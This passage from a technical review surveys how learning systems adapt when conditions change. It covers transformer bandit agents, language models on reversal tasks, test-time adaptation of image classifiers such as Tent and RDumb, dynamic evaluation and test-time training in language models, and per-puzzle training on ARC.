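1. **Windows.** It starts fresh copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm on windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, at random times. If several windows overlap, the copy with the shortest window makes the choice. Each new copy explores again, so it can discover that a neglected option has improved.
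2. **Restarts.** It checks whether rewards have been much higher or much lower than its estimates allow. If so, it discards everything and starts again.

In the example with options A and B, unexpectedly low rewards would show that A had failed, and unexpectedly high rewards in a fresh window could show that it had recovered.

To imitate this, the transformer receives several copies of the history, one for each window length. It blanks out the entries outside the scheduled windows and selects the active copy. To restart, it sets its stored values to zero.

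This is cruder than the regression transformers' averaging over possible changepoints, and a restart discards information about conditions that may return. The guarantee covers the worst case, in which old conditions may never return and remembering them may be useless. If they do return, an agent that remembers them could do better.

The guarantee also assumes that some setting of the transformer's weights can closely reproduce the expert algorithm whose actions it learns to copy. The number of training sequences the proof requires grows slightly faster than T³, where T is the number of rounds the agent acts for, so ten times as many rounds require more than 1,000 times as many sequences.

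The experiments compared a 16-layer GPT-2 model with two standard bandit algorithms, LinUCB and Thompson sampling, and with versions of both that used MASTER. Each round offered ten actions, and the reward depended on an unknown linear rule.

In the first test, rewards were normally between 0 and 1 but rose to between 3 and 4 during two short periods of a 1,000-round episode. The transformer had the lowest regret. But the increase seems to have applied to every action, so the best action probably did not change. The agent mainly had to avoid being misled by the higher rewards.

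In the more informative second test, the researchers multiplied the rewards by a wave that alternated between positive and negative, so the best action became the worst and later the best again. The training waves repeated every 200, 100, 67 or 50 rounds. The transformer again did best on a new wave that repeated about every 56 rounds, within the training range, but it no longer beat the other algorithms on one that repeated every 40 rounds, just outside that range.

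The researchers suggest that training included too few rapidly changing environments. They also note that their bound holds without any assumption about how much the training environments change, but in practice the transformer's advantage did not extend even slightly beyond the rates of change it was trained on.

### Language models that have to choose

A general language model has had no such practice with a particular wave or schedule of rewards. Centaur is an intermediate case, because its developers fine-tuned a language model on people's choices in psychology experiments. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on two options that gave rewards 80% and 20% of the time, then swapped these rates after 50 trials.

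Centaur moved away from the first option only weakly after the swap, and its behaviour varied greatly between runs. In some runs it settled on one option after the first few trials and never switched. Its training data had included a similar task with several reversals, so a lack of relevant examples cannot fully explain the failure.

An agent that kept all its past results could behave the same way. If it chose the first option on all 100 trials, it would have been rewarded about 50% of the time, which still looks better than the other option's 20% at the start. Context inertia is therefore one possible explanation. Another is that the prompt fills up with the model's own repeated choices, and the model continues the pattern. Either way, the result contrasts with the coin experiments, in which most language models forgot old flips too quickly when they only had to predict.

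*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which a player matches cards by colour, shape or number. The player must infer the current rule from feedback of "correct" or "incorrect", and the rule changes during the task. Most of the language models made more perseverative errors (continuing to follow an old rule) than other errors. People and the model from DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern.

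This is weaker evidence of rigidity than it may seem, because even a perfect player will follow the old rule at least once after an unannounced change, and will make few other errors. If the scoring counts that first mistake as perseverative, a perfect player would show the same pattern as most of the language models. Some of the models, including Gemini, were accurate and consistent overall. It would be more useful to count how many times a model follows the old rule after the first "incorrect". Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

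## Image classifiers that retrain on the test stream

Unlike most of the models discussed so far, an image classifier can continue training as images arrive. For example, a classifier trained on clear photographs might start receiving pictures taken in fog or through a scratched lens. The new images come without correct labels, so the updates have to optimize a substitute for accuracy, and improving that substitute can make the predictions worse.

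### Learning from rotated images

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, used rotation as the substitute. The first layers of their network feed two branches. One branch names the object, and the other predicts whether the picture has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A computer can rotate any picture itself, so it always knows the right answer to the second task. The method works as follows:

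1. Train the whole network on labelled photographs, adding the losses of the two tasks.
2. When a test image arrives, make cropped and flipped copies, rotate them, and take ten small steps that reduce the rotation loss by changing the shared layers.
3. Classify the image with the new weights, then go back to the old ones.

An online version keeps the new weights and takes one step per image, on the assumption that conditions stay the same or change smoothly. When the researchers gradually increased the noise in a stream of images, the online version's error rose more slowly than that of a network with fixed weights.

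Calculus shows when a step on one task helps the other. For a small step of size η,

change in classification loss ≈ −η × (∇L_class · ∇L_rotation),

so the step helps if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for convex losses. In their real networks, which are not convex, the agreement between the gradients had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement across 75 sets of corrupted images. But calculating ∇L_class requires the correct label, so nobody can check the condition on a new image in use.

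On video frames, the method raised accuracy from 66.7% to 77.8% for ships but left it at 70.2% for aeroplanes. Most of the aeroplane frames the researchers inspected had black margins on two sides, which revealed the rotation. Without such clues, even people often cannot tell whether a picture of a plane in the sky is upright.

### Lowering the entropy of predictions

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, wanted a method for classifiers that were already trained, without an extra branch. Tent reduces the entropy of the classifier's own predictions,

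H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability of class c. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. The reasoning is that confident predictions are right more often, and that corrupted images make predictions less confident.

Tent changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale each signal x inside the network:

x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β.

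For each new batch of images, Tent recalculates the mean and standard deviation used in the model's normalization layers. It then adjusts those layers' scale and shift parameters by gradient descent to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions. These parameters make up less than 1% of the model's weights. In the paper's experiments, updating all the weights never improved on the original model.

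The main test was ImageNet-C, a set of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object with 15 types of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and frost. Tent's error was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recalculating μ and σ alone. Tent failed on some larger changes. It raised the error of a classifier trained on handwritten digits from 71.3% to 79.8% when the test images were photographs of house numbers.

A classifier with two classes shows how this can go wrong. Let z be its score for a photograph and p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) the probability it gives to "dog". The slope of the entropy is

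dH/dz = −z p(1 − p),

so gradient descent moves each score further in the direction it already has. Photographs also share the adjustable weights. Suppose that the only adjustable weight is a shift added to every score, and that the batch contains a dog with a score of 1.5 and a cat with a score of −0.5. The classifier starts out right about both. With a learning rate of 1, repeated steps on this batch give the following.

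| Steps | Probability of "dog" for the dog | Probability of "dog" for the cat | Average entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 38% | 0.82 |
| 4 | 89% | 52% | 0.75 |
| 8 | 96% | 77% | 0.51 |

At first the dog photograph raises the shift by 0.22 and the cat photograph lowers it by only 0.12. By the fourth step the classifier misclassifies the cat as a dog, and from then on both photographs move the shift in the same direction. The entropy keeps falling as the classifier's wrong prediction becomes more confident.

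### When one corruption follows another

Tent's tests on ImageNet-C used a fresh copy of the original model for each type of image damage. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) presented all 15 types in sequence, without resetting the model or signalling when the type changed. On a version of the test with 100 classes, Tent's error was 37.2% on the first type and 90.4% on the last, compared with 41.2% on the last type for the unadapted model. Researchers call this decline error accumulation, because early mistakes shape the updates that produce later predictions.

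Their own method, CoTTA, uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions, and the teacher's weights are a recency-weighted average of the student's. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.999 as the typical forgetting factor λ, which means an effective window of 1,000 updates. If the original model is unsure about an image, the teacher averages its predictions over many altered copies of the image. At every step, each of the student's weights has a small chance of returning to its original value.

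On a ten-class version of the test, the average error was 43.5% without adaptation and 20.7% with Tent. CoTTA's averaged teacher reduced it to 18.3%, adding the altered copies reduced it to 17.4%, and adding the restoration of old weights reduced it to 16.2%. A version of Tent that reset itself whenever the corruption changed had an error of 18.6%, higher than CoTTA's, even though CoTTA had no information about when the changes occurred.

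### Resetting at fixed intervals

A stream of 15 corruptions can end before a slow decline in an adapting model's accuracy becomes visible. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced the Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC) benchmark, which has 7.5 million images per run, ten times as many as the usual sequence. Every image has two types of corruption, and over the stream one becomes milder as the other becomes more severe. The researchers chose the combinations to keep an unadapted model's accuracy roughly constant, at about 34%, 17% or 2%, so that harder images could not simply explain a fall in an adapting model's accuracy. The benchmark has 27 runs, covering three speeds of change and three orders of corruptions at each accuracy level.

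The RDumb method minimises entropy as Tent does, but skips images whose predictions are too uncertain or too similar to earlier predictions. It resets all the adapted weights to their original values every 1,000 steps. With 64 images per step, it resets every 64,000 images, or about 117 times in a run. ETA makes the same kind of update without resets, and EATA adds a penalty for moving important weights away from their original values.

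The table shows accuracy for one standard network, ResNet-50. The first column of results is for the shorter sequence of 15 corruptions.

| Method | Shorter sequence | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recalculate μ and σ only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
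| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA did very well on the shorter sequence but collapsed on the medium and hard streams. CoTTA also fell well below the unadapted model. EATA was the only elaborate method that stayed above the unadapted model throughout, but when the network was a vision transformer instead, EATA fell below it too, scoring 38.5% against 42.0% on the medium stream. RDumb scored 50.2% with the same network and stream.

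The simple rule in the second row also does well. It recalculates μ and σ from only the latest batch, much like a forecast based on the last observation. On all three long streams, it beat every method in the table except EATA and RDumb.

Resetting works because adaptation is fast and decline is slow. In separate tests, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then lost accuracy more slowly than it had gained it. The model therefore needs only a short time to relearn after a reset. Intervals near the best one gave similar results. On corruptions set aside for tuning, accuracy was 46.0% with a reset every 500 steps, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000. Resetting every 125 steps left too little time to adapt, and accuracy fell to 42.1%.

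In these tests, CoTTA restored 0.1% of the weights at each step, so each weight returned to its original value about once every 1,000 steps, as often as in RDumb. But the weights returned at different times, so the model always contained a mix of restored and altered weights, whereas RDumb removes all the accumulated errors at once. That may explain part of the difference, although the two methods also learn in different ways.

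Press and colleagues tried to explain the collapse with a small two-class model that includes the normalisation step. With moderate noise, minimising entropy moved the boundary between the classes to a good position, where it stayed. With much stronger noise, mostly in a direction unrelated to the classes, the boundary passed through the good position and ended at one that gave confident but inaccurate predictions. The adapted weights kept growing in both the small model and a real network, but in the real network this growth became obvious only after accuracy had collapsed, too late to serve as a warning.

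Gigerenzer could fairly count this result as a win for a heuristic. Discarding everything the model had learned from the test stream at fixed intervals, without trying to detect a change, worked better than several mechanisms designed to decide what to keep. But the simple rule only controls forgetting, and the network it resets is large and was trained on over a million photographs. The rule also relies on the original weights remaining a good starting point. In CCC they always do, because the damage varies but the underlying photographs come from the same collection. If the test data moved steadily away from the training data, each reset would return the model to a more outdated state.

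RDumb's lead has other limits. A weaker penalty raised EATA's accuracy on the shorter sequence to 46.7%, matching RDumb, but made EATA much worse on the hard stream. With one transformer on the hard stream, RDumb scored 8.0%, below the unadapted model's 9.3%.

### Newer methods

Newer methods beat CoTTA on the standard short sequences. In the survey by Maharana and colleagues, RMT, which makes the averaged teacher less sensitive to unreliable predictions, has an error of 13.9% on the ten-class test, compared with CoTTA's 16.2%. The survey's tables do not include RDumb, whose error of 53.5% (46.5% accuracy) on the shorter ImageNet-C sequence is below the lowest error they list, RMT's 54.8%. The comparison is rough because Press and colleagues used 50,000 images per corruption, while the survey gives 5,000 as the standard number.

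Some of the survey's figures also differ greatly from those in the original papers. It reports an error of 34.2% for Tent on the 100-class test, while the CoTTA paper reported 60.9% without resets. Results for Tent on the ten-class test conflict too. Maharana and colleagues write that its error can exceed 50% after ten rounds of the corruptions, but Press and colleagues saw no collapse after 100 million images. These differences may come from settings such as the learning rate, which a user without labels could not reliably choose.

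*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) compares its proposed method, IT, directly with RDumb. It reports that RDumb's accuracy drops sharply after each reset, which matters if a system has to be reliable at every moment, and that one reset interval is unlikely to suit every stream. IT is steadier and more convenient because it needs no reset interval, but its accuracy is about the same as RDumb's. The paper also finds that performance declines on images that aren't artificially corrupted, such as drawings and other artistic versions of familiar objects.

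Methods have the best chance of beating resetting when conditions recur, because RDumb has to relearn fog every time it returns. *Remembering by Reconstructing* (Swinnen and Tuytelaars, 2026) stores a small set of extra weights for each environment, such as a particular room or part of a campus. In use, the network hides parts of recent video frames, tries to reconstruct them, and gives more influence to the stored weights that do this best. Only one number per environment changes, so adaptation can be quick and cannot damage the stored knowledge. Unlike Tent and RDumb, the method requires labelled examples from each environment in advance.

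### What unlabelled images can reveal

Nearly all these tests change only the appearance of images. A foggy photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and the researchers usually shuffle the images to keep the classes balanced. Maharana and colleagues warn that results on such streams do not measure a general ability to adapt.

Class frequencies can change too. Suppose a medical classifier is trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients, and an image shows a pattern three times as common in the diseased. The classifier correctly gives a 75% probability of disease. In a clinic where only 10% of patients have the disease, the odds of disease become 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, so the right probability for the same image is 25%. Minimising entropy would instead push the 75% higher.

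Recalculating μ and σ can also reduce accuracy when one class dominates a batch, as in video, where neighbouring frames tend to show the same things. If a signal is about +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, subtracting the mean changes nothing in a balanced batch, where the mean is 0, but in a batch with only dogs the mean is +1, and subtracting it moves the dogs to around 0, on the boundary between the classes. A method could in principle estimate class frequencies from the unlabelled stream, but Tent treats every shift in the average as a change in appearance.

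If the meaning of the labels changes while the images stay the same, no label-free method can adapt. Suppose a hospital lowers the size at which a growth counts as abnormal. The scans look the same before and after, so a method that receives only scans would make the same updates whether or not the definition had changed. Resetting the model to its original weights would not help, because those weights reflect the old definition.

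In that case the model needs information from outside the images. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists tools, surroundings and users as possible sources. Labels are easier to obtain in some other tasks. Puzzles often come with solved examples, and in next-word prediction the text soon provides the correct word.

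## Language models whose weights are updated as they read

A language model that keeps training as it reads has an advantage over the image classifiers, because the next word in the text serves as the label for each prediction. An update can therefore reduce the model's prediction error instead of only making the model more confident.

The weights then become a second place, besides the context, to store what the model has just read. A standard transformer keeps a separate record of every token in its context and searches all of them for each new prediction. This lets it find an exact name or number, but each prediction takes more computation as the text gets longer. The weights stay the same size however much the model reads, so the computation per prediction stays constant, but each update blends with everything already there. After the context window moves past a passage, the passage's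 effect on the weights lasts until later updates overwrite it or someone restores an earlier copy of the weights.

### Predicting the text, then training on it

Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, improved a method from 2010 called dynamic evaluation. It works through a text one segment at a time:

1. Predict the segment with the current weights and record the loss.
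2. Take a gradient step that reduces the loss on that segment.
3. Move the weights slightly back towards their trained values, then go on to the next segment.

The recorded loss is a fair measure of prediction, because the model trains on a segment only after predicting it. As a formula, with s_i for the segment,

θ_i = θ_(i−1) − η∇L(s_i) + (1 − λ)(θ_trained − θ_(i−1)).

The last term shrinks the distance from the trained weights by a factor of λ at every step, so an update from k segments ago keeps λ^k of its original size. This is recency weighting again, applied to weight changes instead of observations.

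Suppose a model gives "color" a probability of 80% and "colour" 20% wherever one of them must come next, and then starts reading a British book. Its only adjustable weight is a number added to the log odds of "colour". With a learning rate of 1 and nothing pulling the weight back towards its starting value, the probability of "colour" rises to 36% after the word's first appearance, 51% after its second and 63% after its third. Tent's entropy updates would instead push that probability towards zero. The labels are just the next words in the text, so the model trains on false statements in the same way as true ones.

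Krause and colleagues measured perplexity. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. On Wikipedia articles in their original order, dynamic evaluation reduced an LSTM's perplexity from 66.1 to 44.3. The pull towards the trained weights contributed little. For a simpler LSTM tested on newspaper text, gradient steps alone reduced perplexity from 85.6 to 75.6, and adding the pull reduced it to 74.8.

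They also tested a large shift, in which a model trained mostly on English Wikipedia read Spanish speeches from the European Parliament, 10,000 characters at a time. The updated model gained a clear advantage over the frozen one within a few hundred characters, and the advantage was still growing after 10,000. On Wikipedia text, the advantage peaked after 2,000 to 3,000 characters. When the models had to continue the Spanish text, the frozen one soon switched to English, while the updated one kept producing Spanish words and invented words that looked Spanish.

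Transformers benefit less from dynamic evaluation than LSTMs do. On one Wikipedia benchmark, it had cut an LSTM variant's loss from 1.24 to 1.08 bits per character. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models*, Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2019) used it to cut a transformer's loss from 0.99 to 0.94. They concluded that transformers already adapt somewhat better than LSTMs from the context alone but still miss some repeated patterns.

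### A longer context or more updates

If both kinds of memory help, someone with a fixed computing budget has to choose between them. *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues, 2024) compared them using models with 150 million to 1 billion weights. The models were trained on modern web pages and tested on a stream of 100 books published before 1919, about 11.8 million tokens. To vary how much the test text differed from what the models had already learned, the researchers first fine-tuned them on none, 1,000 or 10,000 other books from the same collection.

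Some models had a context of 512 tokens and others 2,048. Each prediction takes less computation with a shorter context, which leaves more for gradient steps. The researchers varied how often each model updated its weights and compared the lowest loss each context length could reach with the same amount of computation.

Without fine-tuning on books, the short context with frequent updates did better than the longer context. Its advantage shrank after fine-tuning on 1,000 books, and after 10,000 the longer context did better. So weight updates help most when the text is unlike the training data, while a longer context helps more when the model is already familiar with such text. Updates still reduced the loss in every condition, and this benefit levelled off instead of disappearing as fine-tuning increased.

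The stream also switched books 99 times. Just after a switch, the continuously updated model often did worse than the frozen one, because it had specialised in the earlier books. Over the whole stream, updating reduced the total loss by 1.3%, or by 2.0% if the model returned to its original weights at the start of each book. These resets resemble RDumb's, but they required knowing where each book began, the same kind of help the KT oracle had in the coin experiments. Rannen-Triki and colleagues also report results for the best of several learning rates in each setting, which a user could not identify before reading the text.

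### Training the update itself

Dynamic evaluation updates a model's weights as it reads, even though the model was trained as if they would stay fixed. Meta-learning can remove this mismatch by including the updates in training.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, put a small model inside each layer of a larger network. (Yu Sun also led the earlier work on rotated images.) The small model's weights W serve as the layer's memory. For each token, the layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q, as in linear attention. The inner loop trains W to predict the value from the key:

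W_t = W_(t−1) − η∇‖W_(t−1)k_t − v_t‖²,

and the layer's output is W_t q_t. This is the simplest version, in which the small model is linear. The outer loop is ordinary training on next-word prediction, except that it runs through all these inner updates. It adjusts how the layer computes keys, values and queries, and so determines what W stores. After training, only the inner loop continues.

If every inner gradient uses the starting weights, with W₀ = 0 and η = ½, the updates simply add up v_t k_tᵀ. That is ungated linear attention, the same memory as in the regression experiments with λ = 1. Using the current weights gives a different result. For a key of length 1,

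W_t k = (1 − 2η)W_(t−1)k + 2ηv,

which is a recency-weighted average with λ = 1 − 2η, but only for that key. What the memory holds for unrelated keys does not fade. A new value for "capital of Brazil" can therefore replace the old one without weakening the entry for "capital of Peru", as long as their keys are sufficiently different. In the full design, η also depends on the token, so training learns how strongly to overwrite.

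In a model with 125 million weights, perplexity fell from 15.2 with the version equivalent to linear attention to 11.1 with the full design. Recomputing the gradients every 16 tokens gave the largest single improvement, 1.7. Models with up to 1.3 billion weights kept improving throughout a context of 32,000 tokens, while Mamba, a recurrent design, stopped improving after 16,000. Sun and colleagues trained and tested these models on books, so the experiment measured performance on long text, not under a shift in distribution.

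Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, dropped the separate task of predicting values from keys. Their inner loop reduces the whole network's next-token loss ℓ, as in dynamic evaluation, with one step for each batch of about 1,000 tokens:

W_i = W_(i−1) − η × (average of ∇ℓ_t(W_(i−1)) over batch i).

The outer loop trains the starting weights W₀ to minimise the average of ℓ_t(W_(i−1)), the loss on each batch after the updates from all earlier batches. This favours starting weights that the updates can improve, whereas ordinary training would minimise the average of ℓ_t(W₀), the loss before any updates.

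In a toy test, the researchers removed attention, so the network saw only the current token and had no other memory. Over 128 tokens, dynamic evaluation barely improved on having no memory, while the end-to-end version almost matched a transformer with full attention.

The main design keeps attention over the last 8,000 tokens and updates some of the weights in the last quarter of the network. Each updated block has a second, fixed component to protect what the model learned in training. With 760 million weights and a context of 8,000 tokens, the loss was 2.827 without updates, 2.818 with a later version of the test-time training layers and 2.805 with the end-to-end method. With 3 billion weights, the method kept its advantage over full attention up to 128,000 tokens and processed a text of that length 2.7 times as fast. Training at 8,000 tokens, the usual length for most of the process,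 was 3.4 times slower than for full attention.

Much of the advantage comes from early tokens, including the first 1,000, before any update has happened, so adaptation does not explain all of it. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this early advantage arises because the model's starting weights need to suit only the next batch, whereas fixed weights have to suit the entire text. They again tested the model on held-out books after fine-tuning it on books. They present the work as continual learning for a changing world, but they did not test it on an unfamiliar kind of text.

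Both methods involve training a model from scratch. In *In-Place Test-Time Training*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead add learned updates to an existing model with 4 billion weights, through further training that takes relatively little compute. Their updates associate each token with the tokens that follow it. If a text contains "passcode 7319", linking "passcode" to "7319" would help the model complete a later mention, whereas linking "passcode" to itself would not. They report better performance on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and treat long text as a practical stand-in for tasks that evolve.

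### Style in the weights, details in the context

A model can have a low average loss without having stored particular facts in its weights. Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in a long text and asked their 3-billion-weight models to retrieve it. The second column below shows how often a randomly placed passkey would fall within the last 8,000 tokens.

| Length of text (tokens) | Passkey within the window | Window only, no updates | End-to-end updates | Full attention |
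|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 26% | 24% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 7% | 6% | 99% |

The updated model seems to have found the passkey only when it was still in the window. Its weights apparently retained nothing usable about the passkey, presumably because a random string does not help predict the rest of a book.

*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) found the same division in current models without any meta-learning. The experiment took one gradient step every 128 tokens, limited the context to about 2,000 tokens and reset the weights after each document. On 20 books, a small Qwen3 model had a loss of 3.093 per token when frozen, 3.091 with the full 32,000-token context and 2.922 with updates. The updates evidently captured vocabulary and style. The tiny benefit from the longer context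 may be specific to this model, since the transformer that Sun and colleagues tested kept improving as its context grew to 32,000 tokens.

On a retrieval test with 16,000 tokens of text, updating the weights of a larger Qwen3 model did not recover the details missing from a short context. The model scored 81% with the full context, 18% with the short context, and still 18% after updating its weights on the whole text.

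Saka also tested Qwen models in which three of every four blocks use a gated form of linear attention. These models gained less than 1% from gradient steps, compared with 5–8% for models with standard attention. Saka attributes the smaller gain to the gated layers already correcting a memory after each token, much as test-time training layers do. If so, a network can do most of this kind of adaptation with its weights frozen, and further training on the text adds little.

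### New text and old knowledge

Most of these methods reset the weights after each document, which protects old knowledge but discards what the model just learned. Keeping up with the news would require lasting changes to the weights. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on web pages collected after each model's original training data ended. They did this training in advance rather than as the models read, then tested the models with true-or-false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news.

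Scores on events after the cutoff improved for five of the six models, and so did scores on earlier events. But these averages hide many answers that changed from right to wrong. For OLMo2 7B, which gained most, 25% of the true-or-false answers about later events changed from wrong to right, and 13% from right to wrong. On earlier events the figures were 26% and 9%. Some of these changes must be lucky or unlucky guesses, since each question had only two possible answers.

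Öncel and colleagues attribute the good retention mainly to repetition. About 60–70% of the web addresses in the new data had appeared in earlier collections, so the models were partly reviewing old material. Forgetting can be much worse. In *When to Review* (2026), continued training nearly tripled a 3-billion-weight Llama model's perplexity on facts from before its cutoff, while reviewing old material at spaced intervals limited the increase to about 30%. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) similarly reports that after a model had learned four sets of 500 facts in turn, its recall of the first set had fallen to 31% of its earlier level.

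Damage can also spread to unrelated skills. Saka trained a 4-billion-weight model on 30 individual facts, with 20 passes over each. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 86.5% to 48.5%, or to 72% when the marking ignored the format of the answer. In another experiment, Saka had a model judge new examples with a rule in its prompt, then trained it to make the same judgements without the prompt. The model applied the rule almost as well as before, and its mathematics score hardly changed. The weights had changed more than in the fact experiment, so the damage depended more on the training objective than on the size of the change.

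In principle, weight updates can draw on text far beyond the context window, and they can change how a model processes language as well as what it can look up, as the Spanish experiment showed. But each separate stream of text needs its own set of changed weights. In 2017, Krause and colleagues made this set smaller by adapting only 250,000 numbers in a model with 46 million weights, which kept about two-thirds of the improvement.

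A model can also keep what it learns as text in its context. In *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a frozen model answer several rewordings of each question and write rules based on the differences between its answers. One rule, from a problem about Henry and three friends sharing pizzas, was to count Henry as well as his friends. The model retrieved relevant rules for later questions, and Zheng and colleagues report that it did better than methods that update weights. For questions with a single answer, their method treats the most common answer as correct, so a mistake repeated across answers can produce a bad rule. But a person can read that rule and delete it, which is much harder with a change spread across millions of weights.

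## Puzzles and games unlike the training examples

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, includes solved examples of the task the model must perform, which ordinary text rarely provides. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the corpus in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. He made every puzzle different so that remembering earlier ones would help little. Researchers in the regression experiments knew exactly which tasks training had left out, but outsiders cannot know this about a large language model, so the test's designers keep some of the puzzles secret.

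### A grid puzzle

Each puzzle usually shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns every input grid into its output grid, and the solver has to draw the output for a new input. In this invented example, each input contains two blocks of coloured cells.

| | Blocks in the input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Red (4 cells), blue (2 cells) | Red block only |
| Example 2 | Red (3 cells), green (5 cells) | Green block only |
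| Example 3 | Blue (6 cells), yellow (1 cell) | Blue block only |
| Test | Yellow (5 cells), red (2 cells) | ? |

"Keep the red block" fits the first example but not the second. "Keep the larger block" fits all three, so the answer is the yellow block. The real puzzles are harder, but they also rely on basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry.

Language models were poor at these puzzles in 2024. GPT-4o, for example, solved 9% of a public set of 400.

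### Practising on a puzzle's own examples

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, updated a language model's weights separately for each puzzle. They first fine-tuned the model on artificial puzzles, then did the following for each test puzzle:

1. Hide the answer to one example and use the other examples as clues. Three examples give three practice puzzles with known answers.
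2. Make more practice puzzles by rotating, flipping or enlarging the grids, swapping colours and reordering the examples, up to a limit of 250.
3. Train a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, on these practice puzzles.
4. Solve several rotated and flipped versions of the real puzzle, turn the answers back, and submit the two most common.

The adapter leaves the original weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, giving W′ = W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, an adapter of the size used here has about 6% as many numbers. Each puzzle gets a fresh adapter, so nothing the model learns from one puzzle affects the next.

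Colour swaps help the model find the right kind of rule. An adapter that learned "keep the red block" would fail on many recoloured copies, while "keep the larger block" works on all of them. The researchers used the swaps to add their knowledge that colours are usually interchangeable in these puzzles.

They tested each part of the method with a model of one billion weights on 80 puzzles.

| Version | Puzzles solved (of 80) |
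|---|---|
| In-context learning only, after fine-tuning | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| Without transformed copies | 13 |
| Training on single input-output pairs, without the other examples | 18 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Training only on the hidden answer, not on the examples' answers too | 26 |

The fourth row suggests that the updates did more than store answers. In the full method, the model practised inferring a rule from examples, and it still had the real puzzle's examples in its context when it answered. In-context learning and weight updates worked better together than either alone.

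The accuracy of a model with eight billion weights on all 400 public puzzles rose from 18.3% to 47.1%, although some of that gain may come from the voting in step 4. Combining the method with another team's model and program-writing system raised the score to 61.9%, close to the human average of 60.2%. The combined system scored only 47.5% on the official semi-private set, and Akyürek and colleagues suggest that those puzzles differ more from the training data. They also tuned their settings on 80 of the public puzzles and acknowledge that the original model may have seen public puzzles in training.

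The gain was smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly verbal tasks, where accuracy rose from 50.5% with in-context learning to 57.8%. The researchers had no rotations or colour swaps to use on these tasks. Accuracy fell on some of them, including evaluating true-or-false expressions, where it dropped from 85.7% to 80.4%. The model probably already knew how to do this from its original training.

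### When one gradient step helps

Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, studied a simpler case that they could solve exactly. Their model is a single layer of linear attention that has to learn a linear rule with d coefficients β. It has n examples in its context and takes one gradient step on k further examples of the same rule. Without noise, its error before the step is approximately A + B, where

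A = ‖β − nWβ‖² and B = n‖β‖²‖W‖².

Here W is the matrix that pretraining has set. The model's average estimate of the coefficients is nWβ, so A is its squared bias, or how far pretraining makes it miss this particular rule. B is the variance that comes from having only n examples in the context. With the best step size, the step reduces the error by approximately

k/(k + d) × A²/(A + B).

The first factor depends on the amount of new data. It is a half when there are as many new examples as coefficients, and approaches 1 as more arrive. The second depends on the mismatch between pretraining and the new rule. Suppose the initial error is 1 and k = d. If the mismatch A accounts for 10% of the error, the step only lowers it to 0.995. If A accounts for 90%, the step lowers it to about 0.6. (A sentence after the theorem in the paper has this backwards, and associates a better match with a larger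 A.)

The step can slightly improve predictions even for a rule from the pretraining distribution, because the pretrained model shrinks its estimates to allow for having few examples. With n = k = d and rules equally likely to point in any direction, the step reduces the error from 0.50 to 0.44, measured as a fraction of the error from always answering zero.

The mismatch is greatest when the new rule uses only inputs that pretraining never used. The regression experiments showed that a longer prompt does not help a frozen network that has learned to ignore those inputs. A gradient step can make the network use them, but a model that starts from zero does even better, because the pretrained weights contribute only noise.

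Starting from zero can also be better for ordinary rules if there are enough new examples. With 400 coefficients and 200 examples in the context, the pretrained model is better up to about 360 training examples. Beyond that, it does worse because a single step can change W only in a limited way and cannot fully undo the effect of pretraining.

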